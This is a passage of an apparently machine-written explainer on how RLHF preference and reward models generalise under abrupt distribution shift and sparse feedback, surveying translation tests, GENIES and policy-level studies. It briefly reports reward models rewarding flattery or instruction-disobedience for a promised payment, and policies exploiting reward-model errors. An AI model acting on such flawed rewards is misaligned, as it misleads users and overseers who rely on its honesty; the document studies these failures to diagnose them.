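# How learned preference models generalise when the situation changes abruptly and feedback is sparse

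## What a preference model learns, and how its situation can change

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two options a person would prefer. Developers of AI assistants train such models on records of human choices, most often between two answers to the same request. They then use the model's predictions because having people judge every answer would be too slow and expensive. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train ChatGPT, in which a preference model scores a language model's answers and the language model is trained to produce answers that score higher. A preference model is useful only for answers that nobody has labelled, so it has to generalise well beyond its training data. Its accuracy often falls when the requests, the answers or the people differ from those in that data. The hardest case is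 a sudden change followed by very little new feedback.

### From choices to scores

A preference model is trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response somebody preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes how annotators talk to a language model through a special interface and mark which of two candidate replies they prefer. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint and so no ties, but its researchers reduced the ratings to a win or loss before training. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but they all share a prompt, so shuffling them into the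 data as if they were independent makes the model overfit.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF Deciphered* that ranking two outputs takes less effort than giving each a precise score, and that scores are more prone to inconsistency. But a ranking is only relative, so the label is the same whether the preferred response is right or just less wrong than the other. Preference data is also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, for batches that arrive weekly over a month or two.

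To fit a model to the comparisons, developers usually take a pretrained language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A preference model that scores each response separately in this way is a reward model. What connects scores to choices is an assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

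$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers A to B, and $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes any difference in scores into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other:

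$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. If the annotator chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.82$, about 0.20. If the annotator chose B, the loss is about 1.70, and the gradient with respect to the two scores is more than four times as large.

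Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds for any constant $c$, because $(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B$. The constant can even differ between prompts, since each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and the comparisons don't determine whether an answer scored 2.0 on a cookery question is better than one scored 1.0 on a tax question.

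For any pair of responses in the data, there is some true rate at which people choose one over the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that minimising the loss brings the predicted rates as close to the true ones as the available scores allow, on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and the model is flexible enough, the predicted rates match the true ones exactly for pairs that the comparisons cover, but there is no guarantee for other pairs.

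The assumption also fails when most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce those choices. The fitted scores are then a compromise that favours the pairs compared most often. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the best-fitting reward model therefore depends on which language model wrote the responses, even with unlimited data. A model that reads both responses together and directly outputs a preference avoids this dependence in the ideal case, but with finite data it too is most reliable on the kinds of responses that were compared often.

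"Near" has a technical meaning here, and the same measure turns up all over the subject. The KL divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and grows as $P$ puts more probability on outcomes to which $Q$ gives little. In RLHF, $P$ is usually the language model in training and $Q$ a frozen copy made before training began. If the frozen copy opens one answer in ten with an apology and the trained model opens nine in ten that way, the divergence on whether to open with an apology is $0.9 \ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9$, about 1.76. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the trained model close to the frozen copy.

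A preference model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the pairs to which a calibrated model gives 0.82, people should choose the predicted winner in about 82 per cent. A model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, leaves each pair's predicted winner unchanged, so accuracy stays the same, but a probability of 0.82 becomes 0.9999997. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) reports a healthy pattern, in which ranking accuracy rises gradually as the gap between the two scores widens. This result comes from one model on one set of comparisons and may not hold on another set.

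### Kinds of reward model and what people do with them

A scalar reward model, the kind described so far, is a language model with an added layer that outputs one number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) calls it "discriminative", and other authors call it "explicit".

An implicit reward model scores a response as $\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ instead of using a scoring layer. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the trained language model gives to the response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that a reference model gives to it (usually the same model before training), and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. A response scores high if training has made the model more likely to write it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that scalar and implicit models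 can share the same starting model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement as text. It is given instructions for judging, a prompt and usually two responses to compare, and it often writes out reasons before its verdict. In one variant, the model is given a single response and asked whether it is good, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the score.

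Reward models of every kind have much the same uses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists policy optimisation, reranking, filtering and automated evaluation, which can be grouped into three. The first is training a policy, the language model whose responses the reward model scores and which learns to score higher. The second is best-of-n selection, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. The third is automatic evaluation, where developers run two systems on the same prompts and count how often the reward model ranks each one's answer higher.

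Meta does all of this in one production system. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a chat model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team fits Bradley–Terry models to annotators' choices, uses a scalar model's scores to guide reinforcement learning, selects high-scoring responses for further training, and estimates win rates between candidate versions before deployment. An error in the reward model can therefore affect both training and evaluation. The team computes win rates with two models, one that scores responses individually and one that compares them in pairs, partly to guard against a policy that has only learned to score well on one of them.

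The free constant cancels in best-of-n, which compares answers to the same prompt. But it can affect another selection rule Lambert describes, which keeps the highest-scoring prompt–response pairs from a whole batch. That rule depends on score differences between prompts, which the loss does not determine.

### What can change

The source is the situation that produced the training comparisons, and the target is the situation in which people use or test the model. Any difference between the two in prompts, responses, people or preferences is a distribution shift. It helps to sort shifts by what has changed.

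The prompts may change. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers, and tested them on mathematics and code. The responses may also change while the prompts stay the same. In the same work, the researchers had the responses in the UltraFeedback test set paraphrased or translated into another language, which changed the wording but kept the content.

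A change in the policy also changes the responses, but here the reward model helps to cause its own shift. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, already describes the problem. The reward model learns from samples of the starting model, and then has to score samples from a policy that training has carried somewhere else. (The policy may also find and exploit the reward model's errors, which makes matters worse.)

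The people whose preferences matter can also change. In Meta's system, trained annotators supply the main reward signal, but the company wants to raise engagement among millions of users who have never seen the annotation guidelines. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the people who evaluate the finished model may also differ from those whose choices trained the reward model. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators who are told to apply a given set of preferences follow those instructions or their own taste.

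Finally, one person's preferences can change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a test built from months of simulated conversation, gives the example of a user who likes Socratic philosophical discussion but prefers direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job but never the new preference. Later she wants advice on whether to put respect before popularity. If the assistant replies with probing questions, it has remembered what she told it but is following a preference she no longer has.

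She is hypothetical, but Li and colleagues also measured how often real events change several of a person's preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants named experiences they were planning, listed six of their own preferences that each experience might affect, and rated those preferences on a seven-point scale before the event and again about two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Participants had chosen preferences they thought the event might affect, and some ratings might have moved without it, so the figure does not estimate how often preferences change in general, but it does show that large changes over two weeks are not rare.

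New prompts, new responses or a new policy change which pairs come up, but the right prediction for any given pair can stay the same, so one scoring function could in principle serve both source and target. When the people change, or one person's preferences change, the same pair can have a different right answer, and then no function of prompt and response alone can be correct for both source and target. Unless the model receives information about who is asking and when, it averages over the differing preferences. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that averaging over annotators can produce scores that match no single person's preferences.

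Real shifts tend to involve several changes at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) train on one helpfulness dataset and test on another. The prompts, response style and annotation rules may all differ between the two, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show which of these caused it.

### Abrupt change with little feedback

A shift is abrupt when there are no intermediate cases and no labels are collected along the way, so abruptness depends on the data collection as much as on the size of the change. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes training both with and without labels collected along the way. In the offline version, annotators supply every label before policy training begins. In the online version, labelling continues during a run of two million training episodes, and the researchers refit the reward model 19 more times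 on samples from the policy as it changes. Three quarters of the additional labels were scheduled for the first half of the run. The policy may change just as much online, but the reward model is also trained on samples from the intermediate stages. The extra labelling mattered for summarisation but not for simpler style tasks.

Preferences can also change gradually or abruptly. *SPRInG* (2026), a method for keeping a personalised language model up to date, assumes that users' preferences drift gradually. HorizonBench assumes that preferences stay constant until a life event resets several of them at once. The human ratings cannot show which assumption is more accurate, because surveys two weeks apart do not distinguish an abrupt change from a fast but gradual one.

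"Sparse feedback" covers four different shortages. (Reinforcement-learning papers also call a reward sparse when it arrives only at the end of a response, which is a separate matter.)

There may be too few labels overall. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this in terms of coverage, the share of all possible prompts, and of all possible responses to them, that have received feedback. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text), there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token sequences, while datasets contain thousands to millions of labels. Many different scoring functions fit such data perfectly but disagree everywhere else. How well a model generalises, however, depends on how much the unlabelled cases resemble the labelled ones, not on coverage alone, which is just as tiny in language tasks that models handle well.

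A dataset may have many labels overall but lack them for the target. Le and colleagues study the extreme case, in which training uses no examples from the target.

Most users will never label more than a handful of comparisons, which may be too few to fit a preference model to one person. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that adapting a model's parameters to so little feedback raises the risk of overfitting. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) addresses this by sharing a set of basic reward functions across all users and fitting only a small set of weights for each. Its method assumes that a user's preferences stay fixed during adaptation, and the paper notes that existing benchmarks mostly record people's preferences at a single point in time.

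The remaining shortage is that users give feedback only on the response they were shown. Meta's users can react with a heart or a thumb, write a comment, or keep chatting, which the team counts if it happens within ten minutes. None of these signals compares two responses, so they don't show how the user would have reacted to a different one. Nie and colleagues found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They ended up using two of the five they list, continuing the chat and the thumbs up, and only to select training data.

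An abrupt shift and sparse feedback are each fairly manageable alone. After an abrupt shift, developers can refit the model if they have plenty of fresh labels. If labels are few but the situation hasn't changed, the model mostly interpolates between cases in its training data. When both problems occur together, the model has to extrapolate, and developers have hardly any feedback with which to correct it.

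The feedback that does arrive is also hard to interpret. Suppose the model from the worked example gives response A a probability of 0.82, but the user's taste has flipped and she now picks B. One such choice is weak evidence of a change, since the old scores predict B 18 times in 100. Three in a row, if the choices are independent, have a probability of about 0.006 under the old scores, which makes a strong case for revising them. Three comparisons of the right kind are few, but the new chief executive supplies none. *SPRInG* identifies the central difficulty as telling a real change of preference from passing noise.

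If feedback covers only the answers the assistant showed, the error can keep itself going. An assistant that keeps giving her Socratic answers collects reactions only to Socratic answers. A thumbs down is evidence that something was wrong with one of them, but not that a direct framework would have been right.

Developers usually check a preference model by measuring its accuracy on source comparisons held back from training. Le and colleagues point out that this tests whether the model has learned the source preferences, not whether its signal remains useful once prompts or styles change. Testing the latter requires labelled comparisons from the target, which are scarce. Researchers therefore treat a second, existing dataset as the target and keep its labels out of training.

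## Experiments that move a preference model to a new situation

Researchers can use a second dataset to stand in for the target situation and treat the difference between source and target accuracy as the effect of the move. But accuracy may also fall because the target comparisons are harder. Random guessing gets half the comparisons right on average, so a fall from 72 to 65 per cent removes nearly a third of the model's margin over chance.

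Two groups published experiments of this kind in 2023. The models they used are long out of date, but later studies have repeated parts of both designs, and some findings have held up better than others.

### Translated prompts and translated responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an existing OpenAssistant reward model on comparisons between summaries, taken from the same collection as the model's training data. They machine-translated the prompts (the texts to summarise), the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. A good translation should not change which summary is better.

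They measured calibration as well as accuracy. To compute the calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten bins by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
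| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6 to 7. The pattern held in all three languages, with slightly worse results in German. Translating the summaries also made calibration worse, while translating the prompts improved it slightly.

Translation gives only one size of shift, so LeVine and colleagues also randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words, raising the probability of a change in steps. Accuracy fell as more words changed. When they changed few words in the responses, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, and the model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence also fell sharply, and the calibration error ended up lower than on the original text. Low calibration error doesn't make a preference model useful,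 because a model that gives every pair a probability near one half and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which response is better. Results on the translated text were roughly like those on text with 15 per cent of its words changed, which is in the overconfident range. LeVine and colleagues note that random words don't represent any real shift, and that the original labels may no longer hold once most of a summary is noise.

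Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. This may mean that the reward model is robust, or that it hardly uses the prompt. A reader who hasn't seen the original text can still judge whether a summary is fluent, but not whether it is faithful. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) supports the second explanation. It reports that deleting the question from worked solutions generally changed a reward model's scores less than deleting part of the solution did. Scores can change a lot without affecting any ranking, so a small change is fairly strong evidence that the model makes little use of the question.

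LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect shifted text from the scores alone, by computing $-\log(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1})$ for each pair, where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the scores of the two responses. The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random shifted example above a random ordinary one, with 0.5 as chance. The detector's AUROC was 0.73 for translated summaries, 0.63 for translated prompts and 0.77 when both were translated. These values are modest, perhaps partly because the formula depends on the absolute level of the scores, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined.

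These results come from one reward model and one dataset, and the translator may have damaged the text. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) also reports unreliable scores for translated responses and suggests distortion in translation as a likely cause.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) repeated the translation test on a much larger scale in *M-RewardBench*, with 25 models and 23 languages. They translated both the prompts and the responses of an existing English benchmark, and had people check the translations to remove bad examples. Accuracy fell by 3 per cent on average for generative reward models and by more than 8 per cent for scalar and implicit ones. Among the ten best models, the drop averaged only about 2 points on reasoning questions, but two of them lost more than 20 points on ordinary chat. Accuracy was higher when the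 translations were better, so poor translation probably caused some of the loss that LeVine and colleagues measured. The loss is still real, and its size depends heavily on the kind of reward model.

Training a reward model on comparisons in the target language may not give the best results in that language. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reports that, on a multilingual benchmark, reward models trained on English comparisons scored higher on average than models trained in the language of the test.

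### New responses or new questions

The finding that shifted responses hurt more than shifted prompts comes from translation and may not apply to other tasks. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of shift in a different way in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They fine-tuned language models to judge pairs of solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, so the right verdict did not depend on taste. Some solutions came from older, weaker models, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of the problems, and others from newer models, which solved 42 to 50 per cent. A judge got credit only if it chose correctly with the solutions in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

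The largest judge had 24 billion parameters. One version learned from the weaker models' solutions by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred texts more probable relative to rejected ones without fitting a separate reward model. On problems it had not seen, it scored 68.6 per cent on the weaker models' solutions and 65.4 per cent on the stronger models'. Before fine-tuning, the same judge scored 40.8 and 38.0 per cent, so most of the drop occurs because the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, rather than because of the shift from the training data.

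A fairer test keeps the solutions being judged fixed and changes the training data. A judge trained on the stronger models' solutions scored 69.7 per cent on them, so the outdated training data lowered the score by 4.4 points. With DPO, the drop was between 4 and 7 points for all three judges trained on mathematics and between 2 and 3 for the two trained on general-knowledge questions. Using judges trained on strong solutions to assess weak ones lowered the largest judge's score by about 2 points and did not lower the other two judges' scores.

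New problems lowered accuracy more. On fresh solutions to problems from its training set, the judge trained on weaker solutions scored 76.6 per cent, 8 points above its score on new problems. The untrained judge did equally well on both sets, so the new problems weren't harder. This result doesn't quite contradict LeVine and colleagues, because the new problems were of the same kind as the old ones. Most likely, the judge had partly learned the answers to the training problems. Testing a judge on problems from its training set therefore overstates its accuracy on new ones, even when every response is new.

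*Divergent Paths* (2026) found a sharper contrast between unseen agent models and unseen benchmarks, though it tested a predictor of whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed, not a preference model. When the training data included attempts by only one agent model, the predictor's average AUROC on an unseen model was 0.795. Adding a second model's attempts at the same tasks raised this to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 it reached on models in its training data. On an unseen benchmark, the predictor did no better than the same text encoder without this training, no matter how many benchmarks the training data included.

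LeVine and colleagues' ranking probably reflects how they changed the prompts. Translating a prompt doesn't change the task, so the same qualities still make a summary good. But if a prompt sets a different task, what makes a response good can change too, and a reward model whose scores depend little on the prompt can't account for that.

### GENIES: large shifts and revealing ones

If AI systems come to do work that people can't check, developers might train a reward model only on work that people can check and hope that it generalises. Nobody can test this directly without labels for the uncheckable work, so Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 substitute tests. Each pairs a source dataset with a target dataset, and people know the right answers in both. Each comparison in a target dataset is between a response that follows an instruction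 and one that doesn't.

Most of the shifts are what they call "extreme": source and target simply look very different. A reward model might learn from Python problems and face questions on US history, or learn from easy puzzles and face hard ones. Other extreme shifts change the language, the quality of both responses, the setting of the task, or how much the instructions resemble ordinary web text. (A related line of research has a strong model learn from a weaker model's labels.)

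Each "probing" shift tests a specific suspicion about what the reward model has learned, though these shifts may look much less dramatic. Some targets contain trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, or users who seem to want flattery. Some instructions ask for an incorrect answer. Others mention a reward for disobeying, such as a request to name, without using capital letters, an animal that barks, even though using capitals would earn the responder $100.

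ChatGPT wrote at least part of most of the datasets. A student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with about 94 per cent of the labels, but with only 61 per cent in a set based on Reddit votes.

Raw accuracy on the target mixes up several things, so Clymer and colleagues use three numbers:

- $S$ is the accuracy on the target of a model trained only on source data.
- $Z$ is the accuracy on the target of the language model with no preference training, if one simply takes whichever response it finds more predictable. Technically this is the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the higher average log probability per token.
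- $T$ is the accuracy that the same language model reaches after training on up to 650 examples from the target, or from a cleaned-up version of it. It serves as a rough ceiling on what the model is capable of.

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

Elicitation, $S/T$, is the share of its ability that the model shows after source training. Differential elicitation, $(S - Z)/T$, subtracts what the model could already do. For a reward model trained on code and tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, $S = 0.588$, $Z = 0.407$ and $T = 0.939$. Elicitation is $0.588/0.939$, about 0.63, and differential elicitation is $0.181/0.939$, about 0.19. Training on code helped, but left more than a third of the model's ability unused.

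A model trained on mathematics and tested on questions about personality traits had $S = 0.650$, $Z = 0.872$ and $T = 1$. Its elicitation is 0.65, almost the same as before, but its differential elicitation is $-0.22$ because the source training made the model much worse than no training at all. Differential elicitation can mislead in the other direction too. For a model trained on code and tested on requests for wrong answers, $S$ is 0.424, $Z$ is 0.184 and the ceiling is 0.952. The differential elicitation of 0.25 looks good, even though the model was still less accurate than a coin toss.

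The main experiments used LLaMA-30B, a 2023 language model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. The model generalised well across the extreme shifts. After training on Python problems, it judged US history answers with 84 per cent accuracy and 87 per cent elicitation, though an appendix gives the accuracy as 90 per cent. After training on normal Python, it reached 96 per cent elicitation on problems in an altered version of the language.

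The same kind of model often failed on the probing shifts. When an instruction mentioned a payment for disobeying, reward models frequently scored the disobedient response higher. Accuracy on this test was 45.6 per cent after training on mathematics and 91.9 per cent after training on examples of the test itself, so the model could learn the distinction but had not learned it from mathematics.

The large shifts made the reward models appear to generalise better than they did, because the rules a model might have learned still agreed on the new subject. Suppose that a model scores responses either by whether they follow the instruction or by whether they resemble a sensible answer found on the web. The two rules nearly always pick the same response on both Python problems and US history questions, so 84 per cent accuracy on US history is no evidence for one over the other. They pick different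 responses when the instruction asks for a wrong answer. The models trained on code that did so well on US history scored 59 per cent on TruthfulQA and 42 per cent when the instruction asked for something incorrect. A target can distinguish the candidate rules only if it contains cases on which they disagree, and the distance between source and target is a poor guide to whether it does.

Clymer and colleagues found signs that the second rule was closer to the truth. Across the 69 shifts, $S$ and $Z$ had a correlation of 0.7, so a fine-tuned model did well mostly where picking the more predictable text already worked. On individual target examples, the fine-tuned model agreed with the predictability rule 70 per cent of the time but judged instruction-following correctly only 66 per cent of the time. Differences in ability can't explain this, because $T$ was close to 1 on most shifts.

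The origin of the habit is harder to establish. Preferred responses in the source data tend to be more predictable, so the model could have learned predictability as a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the preferred response without being the reason for the preference. If so, models should share more mistakes with the rule when the rule works better on their source data. The researchers found only a weak correlation of this kind (0.2). They also trained on sources where the rule is mostly wrong. A learned shortcut should have reversed the link between $S$ and $Z$, but the link only disappeared. They suggest instead that pretraining makes some features, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, more salient than others, though they call the evidence for this weak.

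Replacing just 6 of 650 source examples with target examples sharply increased accuracy on one of the flattery tests. But on another shift, where the shorter response was always better in the source and the longer one always better in the target, the model kept choosing short responses even when a tenth of its training data came from the target. It may have memorised the target examples while still preferring short responses in general. Someone trying to fix a reward model with a handful of new labels therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether they will be enough.

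The team built a benchmark from 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. They compared seven ways of adapting the model, and Mass Mean Shift did best. This method averages the model's internal activations separately over good and bad responses, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. Given a new pair of responses, it picks the one that lies further along that direction. Its differential elicitation averaged 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for LoRA and a rough ceiling of 48 per cent. On 6 of the 15 shifts, it performed near chance or worse.

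Even the 12 per cent looks better than it is. About two thirds of Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA comes from the short-to-long shift, where it scored 0.63, random guessing scored 0.52 and LoRA scored zero. LoRA had been wrong on nearly every example there, so a method could get most of the available score just by forgetting what it had learned from the source data.

### What later work changed

These figures don't estimate how often reward models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the probing shifts to expose failures and chose the 15 benchmark shifts because models did poorly on them. LLaMA-30B, trained on a few hundred examples, also differs greatly from a current reward model. The finding that most needed retesting was that, among models of up to 30 billion parameters, larger ones generalised better across extreme shifts but on average no better across probing shifts,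 and their mistakes overlapped more with those of the predictability rule.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested the effect of scale with far more data. They took pairs of answers from public forums and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. In a first experiment, they trained each reward model on 800,000 pairs. A model trained only on the mathematics board of StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, predicted people's choices between chatbot answers with 62.9 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 62.8 per cent after training on StackExchange as a whole and 55.1 per cent after training on Reddit, which covers far more subjects than mathematics. So transfer across a very large change of subject wasn't limited to 2023 models. The same doubt remains, because the qualities that earn votes on a mathematics board may be common in the answers chatbot users like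 without being the reason they like them.

The scaling experiment used up to 15 million pairs and models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that the loss on tests designed to fool reward models fell steadily as data and model size grew. Subjective tests, which ask what particular people or AI judges like, showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to style, since with more training the reward models gave less weight to length and richness, while some of the people and AI judges still gave them a good deal of weight.

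This disproves any general claim that scale can't help on adversarial tests, but it doesn't settle whether scale helps with the more peculiar GENIES failures. The traps in the later tests are inserted factual errors and answers that are off-topic or incomplete, so the right choice is still the more accurate and helpful response. A reward model could get better at finding that response and still fail when the instruction is to give a wrong one.

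### Testing the policy instead of the reward model

In all these experiments the preference model ranks responses that somebody else has written. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) instead tested policies that write their own responses. They trained the policies on human preferences from a source domain and gave them prompts from a target domain. The win rate is the share of responses that another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged better than a human-written one. GPT-5-nano agreed with people on 62 to 80 per cent of a sample of question-and-answer items, about as often as people agreed with each other.

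A low win rate has more possible causes than a low accuracy. The reward model may rank target responses wrongly, or it may rank them well while the policy fails to apply what it learned to new prompts. In runs that use only source prompts, the reward model never ranks a target response. The judge can also be wrong. Finally, the source and target win rates are measured against human-written responses from different datasets.

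The study compares five training objectives. DPO, KTO and ORPO train the policy on a fixed set of labelled responses, without a separate reward model. Unlike DPO, KTO uses single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary training on the preferred response. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, in which the policy generates new responses and learns from a reward model's scores of them.

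The largest losses came in summarisation, where the source was informal Reddit posts and the target was news articles. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B when all the training data came from Reddit. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example summaries, came before each of the five objectives.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
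| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods which learn from a fixed dataset specialise too much in the source, and that GRPO avoids this. They argue that reinforcement learning keeps drawing new responses from the changing policy, so it doesn't reinforce the same source examples over and over. The gaps do differ greatly, but DPO and GRPO score almost the same on news articles, at 58.1 and 58.8. Their gaps differ because DPO does far better on Reddit posts. PPO's negative gap also comes partly from its source performance, which was worse than with fine-tuning alone. The researchers attribute this to forgetting and unstable training.

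The untrained model already had a gap of 29 points, so the 31.8-point gap should not be attributed to preference training. Clymer and colleagues subtract $Z$ for the same reason. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, DPO added 30 points on the source and 22 on the target, so most of the gain transferred. The gap grew much more in the study's second model, OLMo-3-7B, from under 3 points before training to 21 after supervised fine-tuning on both domains and DPO on Reddit preferences. Its win rate on news articles still rose, from 39 to 67.

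The results of the other two transfers depended heavily on the judge and the source of the training data. Models trained on answers from an engineering forum seemed to lose almost no performance on a cooking forum. However, a second judge, told to penalise answers in the wrong style for the community, scored the models trained only on engineering 3 to 4 points lower. For example, one of these models explained the purpose of putting vegetables under a roast turkey mainly in terms of fat, smoke and fire risk.

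The safety test moved from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence. With a reward model trained on the cybercrime comparisons, GRPO produced safe responses to 43.9 per cent of the cybercrime prompts and 39.5 per cent of the violence prompts. The policy had learned little on cybercrime that could have transferred, so the low figure for violence does not show a failure to transfer.

The most effective remedy was pseudo-labelling, which needs target prompts but no human preferences about them. A larger "teacher" model writes a response to each target prompt, which is treated in training as preferred to the dataset's original human response. With these labels, DPO's win rate on news articles rose from 58.1 to 78.5 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses reached 83.4 per cent without using the rejected responses. On the violence prompts, GRPO with a reward model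 trained on pseudo-labels reached 95.6 per cent.

Some of that improvement could have come from the teacher's general quality rather than from the target prompts, so the researchers tested having the teacher respond to Reddit prompts instead. This raised DPO's win rate on news articles by only about 5 points, and switching to news prompts added nearly 16 more. The amount of pseudo-labelled data mattered much less. Using a tenth of it gave almost the same results, with slightly better ones for three of the four methods tested.

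It is less clear whether pseudo-labelling recovers what people prefer. Training rewards the policy for choosing a teacher's response over a human reference, and a language model then judges whether the policy's output beats a human reference. If that judge generally favours model-written text, the score would rise whether or not readers of news summaries share the preference.

The summaries also became very similar to one another. On a scale of semantic diversity, the pseudo-labelled policies trained on fixed data scored 0.07 or 0.08, compared with 0.46 for supervised fine-tuning on Reddit and 0.24 for DPO on Reddit. About one in ten of the pseudo-labelled summaries followed a stock frame that opened with "The article discusses", which was close to the teacher's rate, compared with about one in 500 of the human summaries. The judge compares one summary with one reference at a time, so it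 can't detect this repetition across articles on different subjects.

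## First view: the training comparisons did not cover the new situation

The simplest explanation for these failures is that the training data lacked the comparisons the model needed. Several experiments fit this explanation. Clymer and colleagues' reward models learned to disregard a payment for disobeying when trained on examples of the test itself, but not when trained on mathematics. News prompts improved Karouzos and colleagues' news summaries far more than Reddit prompts did. In both cases the model was capable of the right behaviour, and changing the data was enough to produce it. If that holds generally, the problem is to work out which comparisons to collect, and preference models don't need a new architecture or loss.

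### Margin and connectivity

Minimising the usual loss guarantees correct predictions only for pairs the comparisons cover. Pukdee and colleagues also work out what accuracy to expect on other pairs, and their answer depends on two quantities.

The margin of a pair is the difference between its true scores, $\Delta_{r^*} = r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')$, where $r^*$ is the scoring function behind people's choices. If the trained model's estimate of this difference is off by less than the margin, the estimate still has the right sign and the model predicts the right winner. For example, an error of 1.5 can't change the predicted winner of a pair with a margin of 2, but it could if the margin were 0.5.

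Connectivity measures how tightly the training comparisons pin down the score differences that matter in the target:

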